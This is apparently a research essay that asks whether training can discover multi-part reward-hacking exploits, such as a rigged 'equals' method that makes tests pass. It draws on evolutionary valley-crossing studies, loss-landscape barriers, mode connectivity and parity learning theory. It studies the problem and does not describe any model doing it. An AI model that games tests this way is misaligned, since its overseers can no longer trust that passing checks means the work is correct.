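The square root comes from the few lines of descent that last a long time. About one new line in *T* survives for *T* generations, and by then it has about *T* members. The second mutation has had roughly *T*² opportunities to occur in that line, and each has a chance of *μ*₁*s* of producing a lasting success. A line is likely to succeed once *T*² × *μ*₁*s* reaches about 1, so *T* must be about 1/√(*μ*₁*s*). The chance of lasting that long is 1/*T*, or about √(*μ*₁*s*). A harmful first mutation usually ends the line within about 1/*δ* generations, before the second mutation has had that many opportunities.

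Weissman and colleagues simulated a population of 100,000 in which the first mutation occurs at a rate of one in a million, the second occurs at a rate of four in 100,000, and the two together give an advantage of 10%. If the first mutation is harmless, *p* is √0.000004, or 0.002, and the expected wait is 1/(0.1 × 0.002) = 5,000 generations. If it reduces fitness by 2%, the wait is about 50,000 generations. It would take about 2.5 million generations for one individual to acquire both mutations at once.

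The difference between a plateau and a barrier is much greater in longer valleys. Suppose the same population needs a third mutation, which also occurs at a rate of four in 100,000. If neither intermediate reduces fitness, the expected wait rises from 5,000 generations to about 35,000. If each reduces fitness by 2%, the wait rises from 50,000 generations to 25 million.

The approximations assume a population large enough for a line to grow without taking over, but not so large that many new lines begin in every generation. In a very small population, the first mutation usually has to spread to everyone by chance before the second appears. With these mutation rates, that would take about a million generations even if the first mutation were harmless.

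### How long is too long?

A similar dispute concerned proteins. In *Simulating evolution by gene duplication of protein features that require multiple amino acid residues* (2004), Behe and the physicist David Snoke modelled a new protein feature that needs two or more specific changes and has no benefit until all are present. The changes had to accumulate in a spare copy of a gene, and other mutations would often disable that copy first. Behe and Snoke concluded that such a feature would generally need a population of at least a billion to become established within 100 million generations.

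The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch replied in *Simple evolutionary pathways to complex proteins* (2005) that this result came from unrealistic assumptions and unsuitable mathematics. In his model, a protein could acquire some of the changes without losing its original function, so those changes could spread harmlessly while the gene was still in use. Features needing several changes could then evolve in populations of moderate size within a million years, or much less.

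Much of the dispute over irreducible complexity was about what the intermediate forms can do. Calling an exploit all-or-nothing similarly leaves open what its partial versions do. A half-built exploit is a much greater obstacle to gradient descent if it breaks an honest program than if it only adds a harmless line of code.

Reaching any result of a certain kind is also more likely than reaching a particular one. Weissman and colleagues found that when separate pathways lead to different advantageous outcomes, the overall rate is the sum of their rates. A training run that is unlikely to find one particular exploit might still be fairly likely to find at least one of a hundred.

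### A landscape with many peaks

Even a fitness landscape full of barriers may be easy to climb. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Andrei Papkou and colleagues used genome editing to make more than 260,000 of the 262,144 possible combinations of nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene. They then measured how well the bacteria grew in the presence of an antibiotic that attacks the gene's protein. The landscape had 514 peaks, each a version of the gene that no single-letter change could improve. A population on one of the lower peaks would have to lose fitness before it could do better. Yet many routes to the highest peaks increased fitness at every step, and simulated populations often reached those peaks.

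The result undermines the inference that a search will usually get stuck in a poor trap if the landscape has many traps. But it covers only nine letters of one gene under one antibiotic, so it is weak evidence about landscapes with billions of dimensions.

*Intermolecular epistasis shaped the function and evolution of an ancient transcription factor* bears more directly on the claim that extra dimensions provide ways around obstacles. The study examined a protein that controls genes by binding to DNA, along with the DNA sites it binds. Many more routes are possible when both the protein and the DNA can change than when only one can. Interactions between the two blocked many of these extra routes, because a change that worked with one version of the partner did not work with another. They also opened some routes, because a change on one side could make a previously harmful change on the other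 side harmless. Extra dimensions therefore help, but less than the number of possible routes would suggest.

### Comparing evolution with gradient descent

Biologists know that the flagellum exists and ask how it arose, but when no model has yet learned an exploit, we don't know whether it will arise at all. A plausible route to the flagellum is enough to answer Behe's claim that evolution could not have built it. A plausible route to an exploit is much weaker evidence that a particular training run will find it.

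Evolution also differs from gradient descent in that it tries many variants at the same time. A few organisms can carry a harmful mutation while the rest of the population is unaffected, which is how one of Lenski's populations got past a step that cut fitness by more than half. Gradient descent usually updates one set of weights. If those weights move into a region of higher loss, no other copies remain at the lower loss, and the slope generally leads back the way they came. Noise in SGD can move the weights a little, but it does not maintain thousands of separate lines of descent, so Weissman's formulas do not apply to ordinary training. Sex also lets many living populations combine mutations from different individuals, and a single network has no counterpart to this. Sex can also break up a useful combination, as Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) noted in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley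 Crossing in Sexual Populations*.

The rollouts in RL look more like a population, since the model tries many different things and training reinforces the successes. But one rollout does not inherit from another. In Weissman's example, a line with a harmless first mutation could survive for hundreds of generations before the second occurred. A rollout with half of an exploit ends with the task, and the next rollout starts again from the model's weights. Half an exploit can persist only if training makes it more common, which might happen by accident when it appears in a rollout that succeeds by legitimate means. Lenski and colleagues suggested that slightly harmful mutations in their organisms spread in much the same way, by "hitchhiking" with useful ones. But in RL the half-exploit will also appear in failed rollouts, and over many rollouts these effects should largely cancel out.

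Gradient descent has an advantage over evolution where the slope is very shallow. Mutations are random, and selection has little effect on very small differences in fitness because chance overwhelms them. Gradient descent can combine a huge number of tiny improvements in one step. Weights can also change by any amount, whereas each position in DNA holds one of four letters. Gradient descent can therefore strengthen two weak parts together, as in the earlier example where the loss was −*ab*. Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability makes a related comparison by treating evolution as a restricted form of learning.

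Mutation has an advantage over gradient descent where there is no slope. Neutral changes can accumulate across a plateau, as they did among the idle instructions in Lenski's digital organisms, but gradient descent stops if every slope is exactly zero. A single mutation can also be a large jump. The duplication that let *E. coli* use citrate rearranged a whole stretch of DNA, and selection acted only on the result. Gradient descent has no equivalent because it follows the local slope.

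Spare capacity in a wide network is only a rough equivalent of gene duplication. A duplicated gene starts as a working copy, while unused parts of a network usually start with random weights and compute nothing useful. The earlier multiplication example had this problem, because a new circuit that does not yet affect the output gets no training. A network may learn the same computation in two places, and one might then change while the other keeps working. But if two units were exact copies, with identical incoming and outgoing connections, gradient descent would give them identical updates, so they would stay identical. Copies of a gene drift apart because random mutations occur in each copy separately.

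Of the biological replies to the irreducible complexity argument, neutral drift applies least well to gradient descent. Unneeded parts can remain in a genome for a long time if they barely reduce fitness, and other parts may come to depend on them. But when training uses weight decay, an unused half of an exploit would tend to fade before the other half appeared, unless its weights also did something useful.

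That exception is the reply about change of function. It applies to gradient descent with almost no change, because it requires only a training process that rewards the parts for some other reason, not a population or drift. The rigged "equals" exploit, for instance, combines several ordinary programming skills: defining a new kind of object, specifying how to compare it with others, and working out what a test checks. Legitimate tasks can reward each of these separately. The reply about temporary supports applies similarly, since early tasks might reward a cruder trick that later tasks do not. Muller's account also applies, because training can make a model rely on something that was at first helpful but not necessary.

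The parts still have to be combined. In 19 of Lenski's 23 successful populations, one last mutation was enough to produce EQU, and random copying errors eventually supplied it. A language model that already has the relevant skills must likewise combine them in at least one attempt before RL can reward the combination, but it can search for the combination on purpose, while an organism has to wait for a mutation. In Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 simulation, individuals could search for a solution by learning during their lifetimes, which helped evolution find it even though partial solutions earned no reward.

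## Do high-dimensional loss landscapes contain barriers that stop training?

Gradient descent usually moves only one set of weights, so barriers should matter more in training than in evolution, if large networks have them at all. Work since about 2014 has cast considerable doubt on researchers' long-held assumption that they do, though most of that work concerns small image classifiers.

### Local minima and saddle points

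At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. The gradient is zero there, so gradient descent stops even if the loss is much lower elsewhere. The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

Curvature, the rate at which the slopes change as the weights change, distinguishes a local minimum from a saddle point. The Hessian is a table of these rates, with one row and one column for each weight. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The point is a local minimum if they are all positive, and a saddle point if some are positive and some are negative.

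Training on the two-part exploit whose loss was −*ab* starts at a saddle point. When both weights are 0, both slopes are 0, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are −1 and +1. Raising both weights by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 increases it by 0.01.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that when training stalls, the cause is usually a saddle point. The exchange over multiplication circuits included a crude version of this argument, that so many independent directions can hardly all be blocked. Dauphin and colleagues relied on a more careful result by the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean, who studied random functions of many variables. At points where all the slopes are zero, the share of directions that curve downwards rises with the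 loss. Such points therefore almost always have a way down if their loss is high, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

This result assumes that the loss is a typical draw from a family of Gaussian random functions. The Hessian then behaves like a matrix of independent random numbers, apart from a shift that depends on the loss. Real networks don't fit this assumption because their neurons are interchangeable, the weights in one layer multiply those in the next, and training has adjusted all the weights to work together.

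Dauphin and colleagues checked the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, using shrunken versions of two standard image datasets. As predicted, points with higher loss had more downward directions. The eigenvalues did not exactly follow the predicted distribution, and many were close to zero, so the landscape around these points was nearly flat in many directions.

Even if the theory holds for large networks, it is only weak evidence that gradient descent can find exploits. A path down from a saddle point need not lead to an exploit. Also, a model that already solves most of its tasks honestly may have a low loss, and the theory predicts that true local minima occur at low loss.

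Training leaves a saddle point faster when the loss curves downwards more strongly. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, the two weights in the −*ab* example grew a hundredfold in about fifty steps. With a curvature of −0.001, they would need about 46,000 steps to grow as much.

### Traps in very small networks

Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that bad local minima exist in one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise (ReLU). The network's output is the total of its neurons' outputs. They set up a target network of this kind and trained a second network of the same size to reproduce its output on random inputs. A perfect solution always exists because the second network can copy each neuron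 of the first.

For each network size, plain gradient descent ran from 1,000 random starting points. It ended in a bad local minimum in 0.3% of runs with six neurons, 34.6% with ten, and 94% with twenty.

Safran and Shamir used a computer-assisted proof to show that these were true traps. At each stopping point, the slopes were almost zero, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly positive, and the loss was clearly above zero. They used high-precision arithmetic to rule out rounding errors, then showed that the loss was higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at the point itself, so the sphere must enclose a local minimum.

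In the six-neuron trap, each target neuron responds to just one of six inputs. Five neurons of the trained network had each nearly copied a target neuron, but also responded a little to the sixth input. The remaining neuron, which should have handled that input, responded to it with the wrong sign. To reach the perfect solution, this neuron's response would have to reverse while the other five stopped responding to the sixth input. Every small step raises the loss, including steps towards the perfect solution. Someone who believes in all-or-nothing exploits has this kind of situation in mind.

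The trapped networks were still fairly good. At twenty neurons their average loss was 0.033, whereas always guessing the target's average output would give a loss of about 3.4. The traps are therefore compatible with Bray and Dean's result, which allows local minima at a low loss. But they are strong evidence against the cruder argument that traps should become rarer as the number of weights grows. Here, traps went from very rare to almost unavoidable as the number of weights rose from 36 to 400.

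### Measuring the barrier between two networks

Researchers who study larger networks usually can't prove that a point is a local minimum. They take two trained networks, A and B, and check what happens to the loss on the straight line between their weights. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a steady blend of the losses at the two ends:

> barrier = largest value, for *t* from 0 to 1, of
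> loss((1 − *t*)A + *t*B) − [(1 − *t*) × loss(A) + *t* × loss(B)]

*BUMP* (2026) uses a version that subtracts the average of the two end losses instead, which makes little difference when they are about equal.

The formula can overstate how far the loss must rise to reach an exploit, because an exploit is supposed to have a lower loss than the honest solution. In the earlier example where the loss was *a* + *b* − *ab*, the start had a loss of 0 and the exploit, at *a* = *b* = 3, had a loss of −3. Halfway along the line, the loss is 0.75 and the average of the losses at the two ends is −1.5, so the barrier is 2.25. But the loss only has to rise by 1. A line on which the loss fell slowly at first and quickly later would also have a positive barrier, even though the loss never rose.

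A barrier on the straight line between two networks may also come only from the order of their neurons. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their neurons arranged differently, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons. *BUMP* describes work by Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues, who reordered one network's neurons to match the other's and found that some pairs then had no barrier between them.

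### Curved paths around the barrier

The loss can rise along the straight line between two points even when another path between them avoids the rise. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss is (*a*² + *b*² − 1)². The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the origin, where the loss is 1, but the loss stays at 0 along the circle of radius 1 that also connects them.

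Image networks trained separately from different random weights can often be connected by curved paths of low loss, a property known as mode connectivity. Two groups found this in 2018: Timur Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Felix Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Garipov's method puts a bend in the line between two networks and trains the position of the bend until the loss is low all along the curve. Draxler's method places a chain of points between the networks, links them as if by springs, and moves the chain sideways into a region of low loss.

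*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later found regions of low loss with several dimensions, not just curves. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) suggests that every solution SGD finds may belong to one connected region.

Straight paths between trained networks avoid barriers only under special conditions. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), copied a partly trained network and finished training the two copies on the same data in different random orders. A barrier lay between the finished networks if the copies separated early in training, but not if they separated later. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment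 and confirmed that this later point can still be quite early in the run. Image networks apparently settle into one region of the landscape well before they finish learning. If language models do too, they may be most likely to move to a different region before they are capable of an intricate exploit.

The curved paths are good evidence against isolated valleys, but weaker evidence about whether training gets stuck. Both 2018 methods start with two networks and find a path between them, while training has only one network and no information about where the other is. Bad local minima can also exist even when the good solutions are connected. Safran and Shamir's all lie above the lowest loss, so a path between two networks at the lowest loss doesn't help a network stuck in one of those minima.

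The argument about exploits depends on whether some path leads from an honest network to the exploit without the loss ever rising above its starting value. Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna studied a similar question, whether all the weights with a loss below a given level form a single connected set. They found no bad valleys in the cases they examined. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey, warns that this is not a general theorem about deep networks.

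### From a shortcut to the intended solution

Most of these experiments compared networks that had probably learned to do the task in similar ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that did the task in different ways, so it is the closest test of moving between an intended solution and a shortcut.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. In some training sets, the photographs had an added box of three by three pixels whose position indicated the class. A network could then score well by finding the box and ignoring the photograph. To check what it relied on, each network was tested with the box removed, with the box moved to a random place, and with the box kept but the photograph swapped for one of another class. Networks trained with the box depended on it, while moving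 the box did not affect networks trained without it.

Lubana and colleagues first drew on a theorem by Berfin Simsek and colleagues. Under this theorem, a path of zero loss connects any two networks that fit the training data perfectly, however each solves the task, provided each layer has at least one more neuron than the minimum needed for that fit. The proof covers certain smooth kinds of neuron, including close approximations to ReLU but not ReLU itself. It also requires a perfect fit, which a language model can't reach in pretraining because nobody can predict text perfectly.

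In the experiments, a curve with a single bend was enough to connect a network that used the box to one that used the photograph. No straight path worked, even with the neurons reordered. Accuracy along the curve stayed high on the data used to find the curve, but not on the altered images. A network could therefore switch methods with almost no effect on its training loss.

From this and similar results, Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no straight path of low loss connects two networks after reordering their neurons, the networks must use different methods. They proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer. A blend of two such networks works only if matching neurons switch on for the same inputs. Neurons that detect a simple feature switch on for different inputs than neurons that detect a complicated one. Networks that use different features of similar complexity may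 still have a straight path between them. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found a related pattern in networks that classify text.

So the straight-line barrier is a sign that two networks work differently, but it doesn't show that training can't get from one to the other. Lubana and colleagues also tested that more directly. They took networks that relied on the box and trained them further on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The results below give the percentage of correct answers for networks that had originally trained with the box in 60% of the photographs.

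| Further training | No box | Box marks the right class | Box in a random place | Photograph swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Medium steps | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| With a term that rewards a barrier | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary further training, the networks could classify photographs without a box reasonably well, but they still followed the box when one was present. Networks trained with small steps gave the class marked by the box 90.1% of the time even when the photograph showed something else.

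The last row comes from Lubana and colleagues' method, which adds two terms to the loss. The first rewards a barrier between the new network and the old one, and the second encourages the network to treat photographs with and without boxes alike. These networks almost entirely ignored the box. When the photograph and the box disagreed, they chose the box's class less often than chance. Both terms helped, but the first was essential on a harder dataset with a hundred classes, where the networks followed the box 14.6% of the time with that term and 81.6% without it.

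The first two rows have a simpler explanation than a barrier that trapped the networks in the shortcut, though Lubana and colleagues do write that further training may have to get over one. The new photographs contained no boxes, so the weights that detected boxes had little effect on the loss, and gradient descent would have changed them little. Photographs with misleading boxes would have changed those weights more, because relying on the boxes would have increased the loss.

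The experiment also runs in the opposite direction from the argument about exploits, which starts from an honest network. The box is an unusually easy shortcut, because it is much simpler to recognise than a cat, and a network that gets slightly better at finding it immediately gets more answers right. The results make it hard to claim that different methods lie in parts of the loss landscape separated by barriers. They don't show whether gradient descent would find a shortcut that is harder to learn than the honest solution and doesn't lower the loss until it is complete.

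### Why training does not follow a flat path

A path of constant loss has no slope along it, so the gradient doesn't push a network in either direction. In the circle example, a network at (1, 0) has a loss of 0 and stays there. Di Carlo and colleagues found that noise in SGD often holds a network in place instead of carrying it slowly along such a path.

Suppose the loss near a flat path is

> loss = ½ × *g*(*y*) × *x*²

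Here *y* is the position along the path, *x* is the distance from the valley floor, and *g* is the steepness of the walls, which can vary along the path. On the floor, where *x* is 0, the loss is 0 everywhere. But noise keeps moving the network a little way up the walls, where the loss also has a slope along the path of ½*g*′(*y*)*x*². This slope pushes the network towards places where the walls are less steep. The average push is proportional to the amount of noise, which grows with the step size and shrinks as the batch size increases.

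Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Along the paths between trained networks, the loss was flat and often a little lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply in the middle. The researchers placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back onto the path every fifteen steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, and did so faster with larger steps or smaller batches. They drifted this way even where the loss rose slightly, so the push from the noise was stronger than the gradient. When they weren't moved back, the networks left the path in other directions.

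So a gentle slope towards an exploit might not be enough if the valley narrows along the way, though noise would help if it widens. Di Carlo and colleagues note that their methods may favour some of the many existing paths over others, and we can't tell from their image networks whether a path to an exploit would narrow or widen.

### Noise, large steps and spare neurons

Noise can also carry a network over a barrier. In the standard physical model of a randomly moving particle, the expected time to cross a barrier grows with *e* raised to the power of the barrier's height divided by the noise level. If the barrier is 20 times the noise level, doubling the noise makes the crossing time about 22,000 times shorter. Low barriers therefore barely slow training, but moderately high ones can trap a network for longer than any training run. The noise in SGD varies with direction and with the weights,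 so these figures are only a rough guide.

Large steps get a network out of narrow valleys. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *h*, each step multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by 1 minus the step size times *h*. If the step size is 0.1 and the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the network 1.5 times as far away on the other side. With a step size of 0.1, the network can't settle in valleys with curvature above 20. With a step size of 0.01, it can settle wherever the curvature is below 200.

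When Lubana and colleagues trained their box-reliant networks further on photographs without boxes, large steps removed the reliance on the box, and a barrier lay between the old network and the new one. But large steps also destroy much of what a network has learned. Accuracy was often poor when they used only 2,500 photographs, and they compare the procedure to training from scratch. A developer who wants to keep a model's existing abilities would avoid steps that large, which would also prevent training from reaching exploits this way.

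Spare neurons let training go around a barrier. When Safran and Shamir gave the trained network one more neuron than the target, the share of runs that got stuck fell from 34.6% to 0.1% for a target with ten neurons, and from 93.4% to 49.1% for one with nineteen. With two or more spare neurons, they found no traps in networks of up to twenty neurons.

The six-neuron trap suggests why. No small change to the existing neurons lowers the loss, but adding a very weak neuron that responds to the neglected sixth input does. Putting the trapped weights into Safran and Shamir's formula gives a slope of about −0.03. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by strengthening the new neuron, without the others first having to change together. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) also found that large networks generally have lower barriers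 than small ones.

The enormous number of neurons in modern language models is probably the best reason to doubt that they get stuck as Safran and Shamir's networks did. But a spare neuron helps because it is useful by itself from the beginning, while the parts of an all-or-nothing exploit are useful only together.

### Measurements on language models

Evidence from language models is recent and limited. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) studied small GPT-2-type models with about 30 million and 50 million weights. An earlier method for finding paths had left a noticeable barrier between trained models, but an improved method that joins several straight segments made the barrier much smaller. So at least some reported barriers come from not searching hard enough for a path. The paper also proves that barriers can be real in narrow networks, where the set of perfect solutions can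 split into separate pieces and different versions of gradient descent can end up in different pieces. In wide enough networks, the set is connected.

These models are far smaller than the trillion-weight model that Tang and colleagues trained, and they were not trained with RL. Researchers have studied other kinds of network even less. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) found low-loss paths for a network that generates images and one that matches images to captions, and described connectivity outside classifiers as largely unexplored.

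Researchers studying larger language models have mostly measured how much the weights can change before performance suffers. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that as the weights change, the probability the model assigns to the correct text falls gradually, while the accuracy of its final answers stays level across a wide region and then drops. Inside that region, the model often words its answers differently but still gets them right.

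A pass-or-fail test can therefore make a landscape look flat even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, as they would in the earlier example of a hack that takes five actions.

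## What if nothing blocks the way but no slope points to the exploit?

Training can also stall where the landscape has no barriers but is almost flat. Suppose an exploit has *k* parts, one weight sets the strength of each part, and the payoff is the product of these weights. The loss is minus the payoff:

> loss = −(*w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *wₖ*)

Every weight starts at 0.1. Strengthening any part raises the payoff, so gradient descent improves the score at every step. But the slope for each weight equals the product of all the other weights, which starts at 0.1 with two parts and at 0.1⁹, or one billionth, with ten.

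To work out how long training takes, imagine gradient descent with extremely small steps, and let a weight whose slope has size *s* change by *s* in one unit of time. With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps. The weights stay equal, so each one grows at a rate of *w*ᵏ⁻¹. If there are more than two parts and the weights start at *w*₀, they take off after roughly

> time ≈ 1 / [(*k* − 2) × *w*₀ᵏ⁻²]

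| Number of parts | Size of each slope at the start | Time until every weight reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 333 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 12.5 million |

With ten parts, more than 99% of the time passes before the weights double, and at that point the payoff is still only about one ten-millionth.

Now suppose each part also improves the score by one tenth of its strength by itself. Each slope then has a size of at least 0.1, so the ten weights get from 0.1 to 1 in at most 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 units of time. Both versions have a path to the exploit that improves the score at every step, but gradient descent may never reach the exploit in the first version.

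Larger steps help little. A step size a hundred million times larger would make up for the small slopes, but the network could not then settle in any valley with ordinary curvature. Some optimisers enlarge the steps only for weights whose recent gradients were small, which helps if the slope estimates are accurate. But the error in SGD's estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. If the error from one sample is about 1, distinguishing a slope of one billionth from zero takes about 10¹⁸ samples. Even a very weak penalty on large weights would stop the weights from growing, because at the start it only has to shrink each weight by more than a hundred-millionth of its size per unit of time.

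The starting point matters much more. If all ten weights start at 0.5 instead of 0.1, they reach 1 after about 32 units of time instead of 12.5 million.

### A function with no partial credit

Parity functions are a standard example in learning theory of a target with no partial payoff. The input is a string of *d* bits (0s and 1s), and someone has secretly chosen some of the positions. The correct answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 10110 is "odd", because those positions contain three 1s.

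Suppose a learner has found two of the three positions and ignores the third. If the inputs are random, the third bit reverses the correct answer half the time, so the learner is right half the time, no better than guessing. More generally, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. With the squared error as the loss, the slope for a weight is the average, over all inputs, of

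> (network's output − correct answer) × (rate at which the output changes with the weight)

Only the correct answer depends on the secret positions. They therefore affect the slope only through the correlation between the correct answer and the second factor, which is the same function of the input whatever the secret is. There are 2ᵈ possible parity functions, and none of them correlates with any other. They behave like perpendicular axes in a space with 2ᵈ dimensions. An arrow of fixed length can't point far along all of these axes at once, because the squares of its components add up to its squared length. On average, each axis gets at most a 1/2ᵈ share. Hence

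> average squared effect of the secret on the gradient ≤ *G*² / 2ᵈ

where *G* measures how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. For 30 bits, the secret typically changes the gradient by no more than *G*/32,768. For 100 bits, the limit is about *G*/10¹⁵, and the arithmetic that computers commonly use for training keeps only about seven digits. The gradient at any given weights is almost the same whichever positions are the right ones, so it can't guide training towards them.

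Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on this problem. The networks had enough neurons to represent any parity function, but their accuracy fell as the strings got longer. At about 30 bits, they did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers attributed the failure to uninformative gradients rather than bad local minima or saddle points. In a related task with images, extra training on the intermediate answers made learning much faster.

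*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to any family of target functions in which one function's answers reveal almost nothing about another's unless the inputs are carefully chosen. An exploit would resemble parity if it were one of an enormous number of possible combinations and an almost correct combination earned no more reward than a completely wrong one. This condition is demanding, because even a bug that requires a program to call five functions in the right order may have many near misses that produce an informative error or pass one extra test.

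### Hidden progress

Parity is easier when the secret contains only a few positions. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible secrets, which a computer can check one by one. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether SGD could find such a secret without being told that it was small.

Gradient descent could still solve the task. Researchers trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four secret positions. They also varied the loss function, the number of examples per step and the distribution of the starting weights. In every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one step size. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, where *n* is the number of bits and *k* is the number of secret positions.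 A broad class of algorithms that rely on noisy averages over the data can't do much better.

Most of the training curves had the same shape as in the ten-part example, with accuracy staying near chance for a long time and then rising suddenly. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that SGD was not just wandering at random until it happened to find the answer. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs with the same starting weights took about the same time even when they trained on different examples. If each neuron were searching separately, a much wider network should have learned proportionally faster, but it did not.

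The networks were in fact improving throughout. In a small example, the input has five bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the bits at two secret positions. A single ReLU neuron, with a weight of 1 on every bit, is active when most of the bits are +1. Its loss is minus the correct answer times its output. With the slopes averaged over all 32 inputs, the first step of gradient descent increases each of the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the step size and reduces each of the other three by 0.0625 times the step size. These changes already show which bits matter, although a single neuron can't compute the product and so can't solve the task.

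The difference between relevant and irrelevant slopes shrinks quickly as the number of bits, *n*, and the number of secret positions, *k*, increase. Barak and colleagues calculated that it is about 1/*n*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² for a neuron of this kind, so detecting it takes about *n*ᵏ⁻¹ examples. For 51 bits and four secret positions, that is roughly 130,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. SGD adds up these small differences over many steps, so the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose long before accuracy did. It rose differently when the researchers trained on random answers.

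Barak and colleagues also analysed a network whose slopes follow exactly the rule in the opening example. The network divides the bits into *k* groups with one secret position in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. The average slope for each relevant weight is minus the product of the other relevant weights. They proved that if the secret has at least three positions and the groups are large, the error rate stays at or above 49% for almost all of training.

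A related experiment suggests that training can build parts of a network that aren't useful by themselves. A deep network did no better than chance when the researchers trained it one layer at a time, but it became almost perfect when they trained all the layers together, much as the two weights could grow together when the loss was −*ab*.

A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence against progress towards an exploit. But these networks had nothing else to learn. In a language model, slopes from thousands of honest tasks would act on the same weights and could easily outweigh or reverse a tiny slope towards an exploit.

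### Climbing a staircase

Partial payoffs can make the same combination far easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets. Both depend on three unknown inputs out of *d*, and each input is +1 or −1:

> *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃
>
> *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

The first target is the parity of three inputs, written as their product. The second adds two simpler terms to that product. Methods that only combine a fixed set of features need about *d*³ examples for either target. Neural networks learn the second with a number of examples proportional to *d*, but they need more than that for the first.

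The simpler terms help because each one increases the slopes for the next. At a random start with 1,000 inputs, a neuron's weight on each input is typically about 0.03. When the target is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone, the slope for each relevant weight is roughly proportional to the product of the other two, which is about 0.001. In the second target, the term *x*₁ correlates with the first input, so the weight on that input grows quickly. The slope that *x*₁*x*₂ produces for the second weight depends on the size of the first, which is now large, so the second weight grows too. These two weights then produce a large slope for the third.

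A follow-up, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), defined a target's leap. The target is written as a sum of products, and its leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1, because each product adds one input. The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone has a leap of 3, and *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has a leap of 2.

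The steps don't have to build the final combination gradually. The target *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ also has a leap of 1, although it contains no products of two or three inputs. The network finds each input separately, so by the time it learns the product, it no longer has to search among 1,000 candidates. If exploits work similarly, it may be enough for training to reward each part somewhere, without rewarding every partial combination. Abbe and colleagues caution that this holds when the number of relevant inputs is small, because learning a complicated function of many inputs can be hard even after the network has found them.

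They conjectured that SGD, seeing each example once, needs about *d* to the power max(leap − 1, 1) steps. Each step calculates slopes for *d* inputs, so the total time is about

> *d*^max(leap, 2)

The exponent roughly follows from the slopes in the earlier example. With a leap of 3 and 1,000 inputs, each slope is about 0.001. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, detecting the slope takes about 1/0.001² examples, which is a million, or *d*². The table gives approximate values for 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

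| Leap | Example | Training steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | *x*₁*x*₂ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 1 million | 1 billion |
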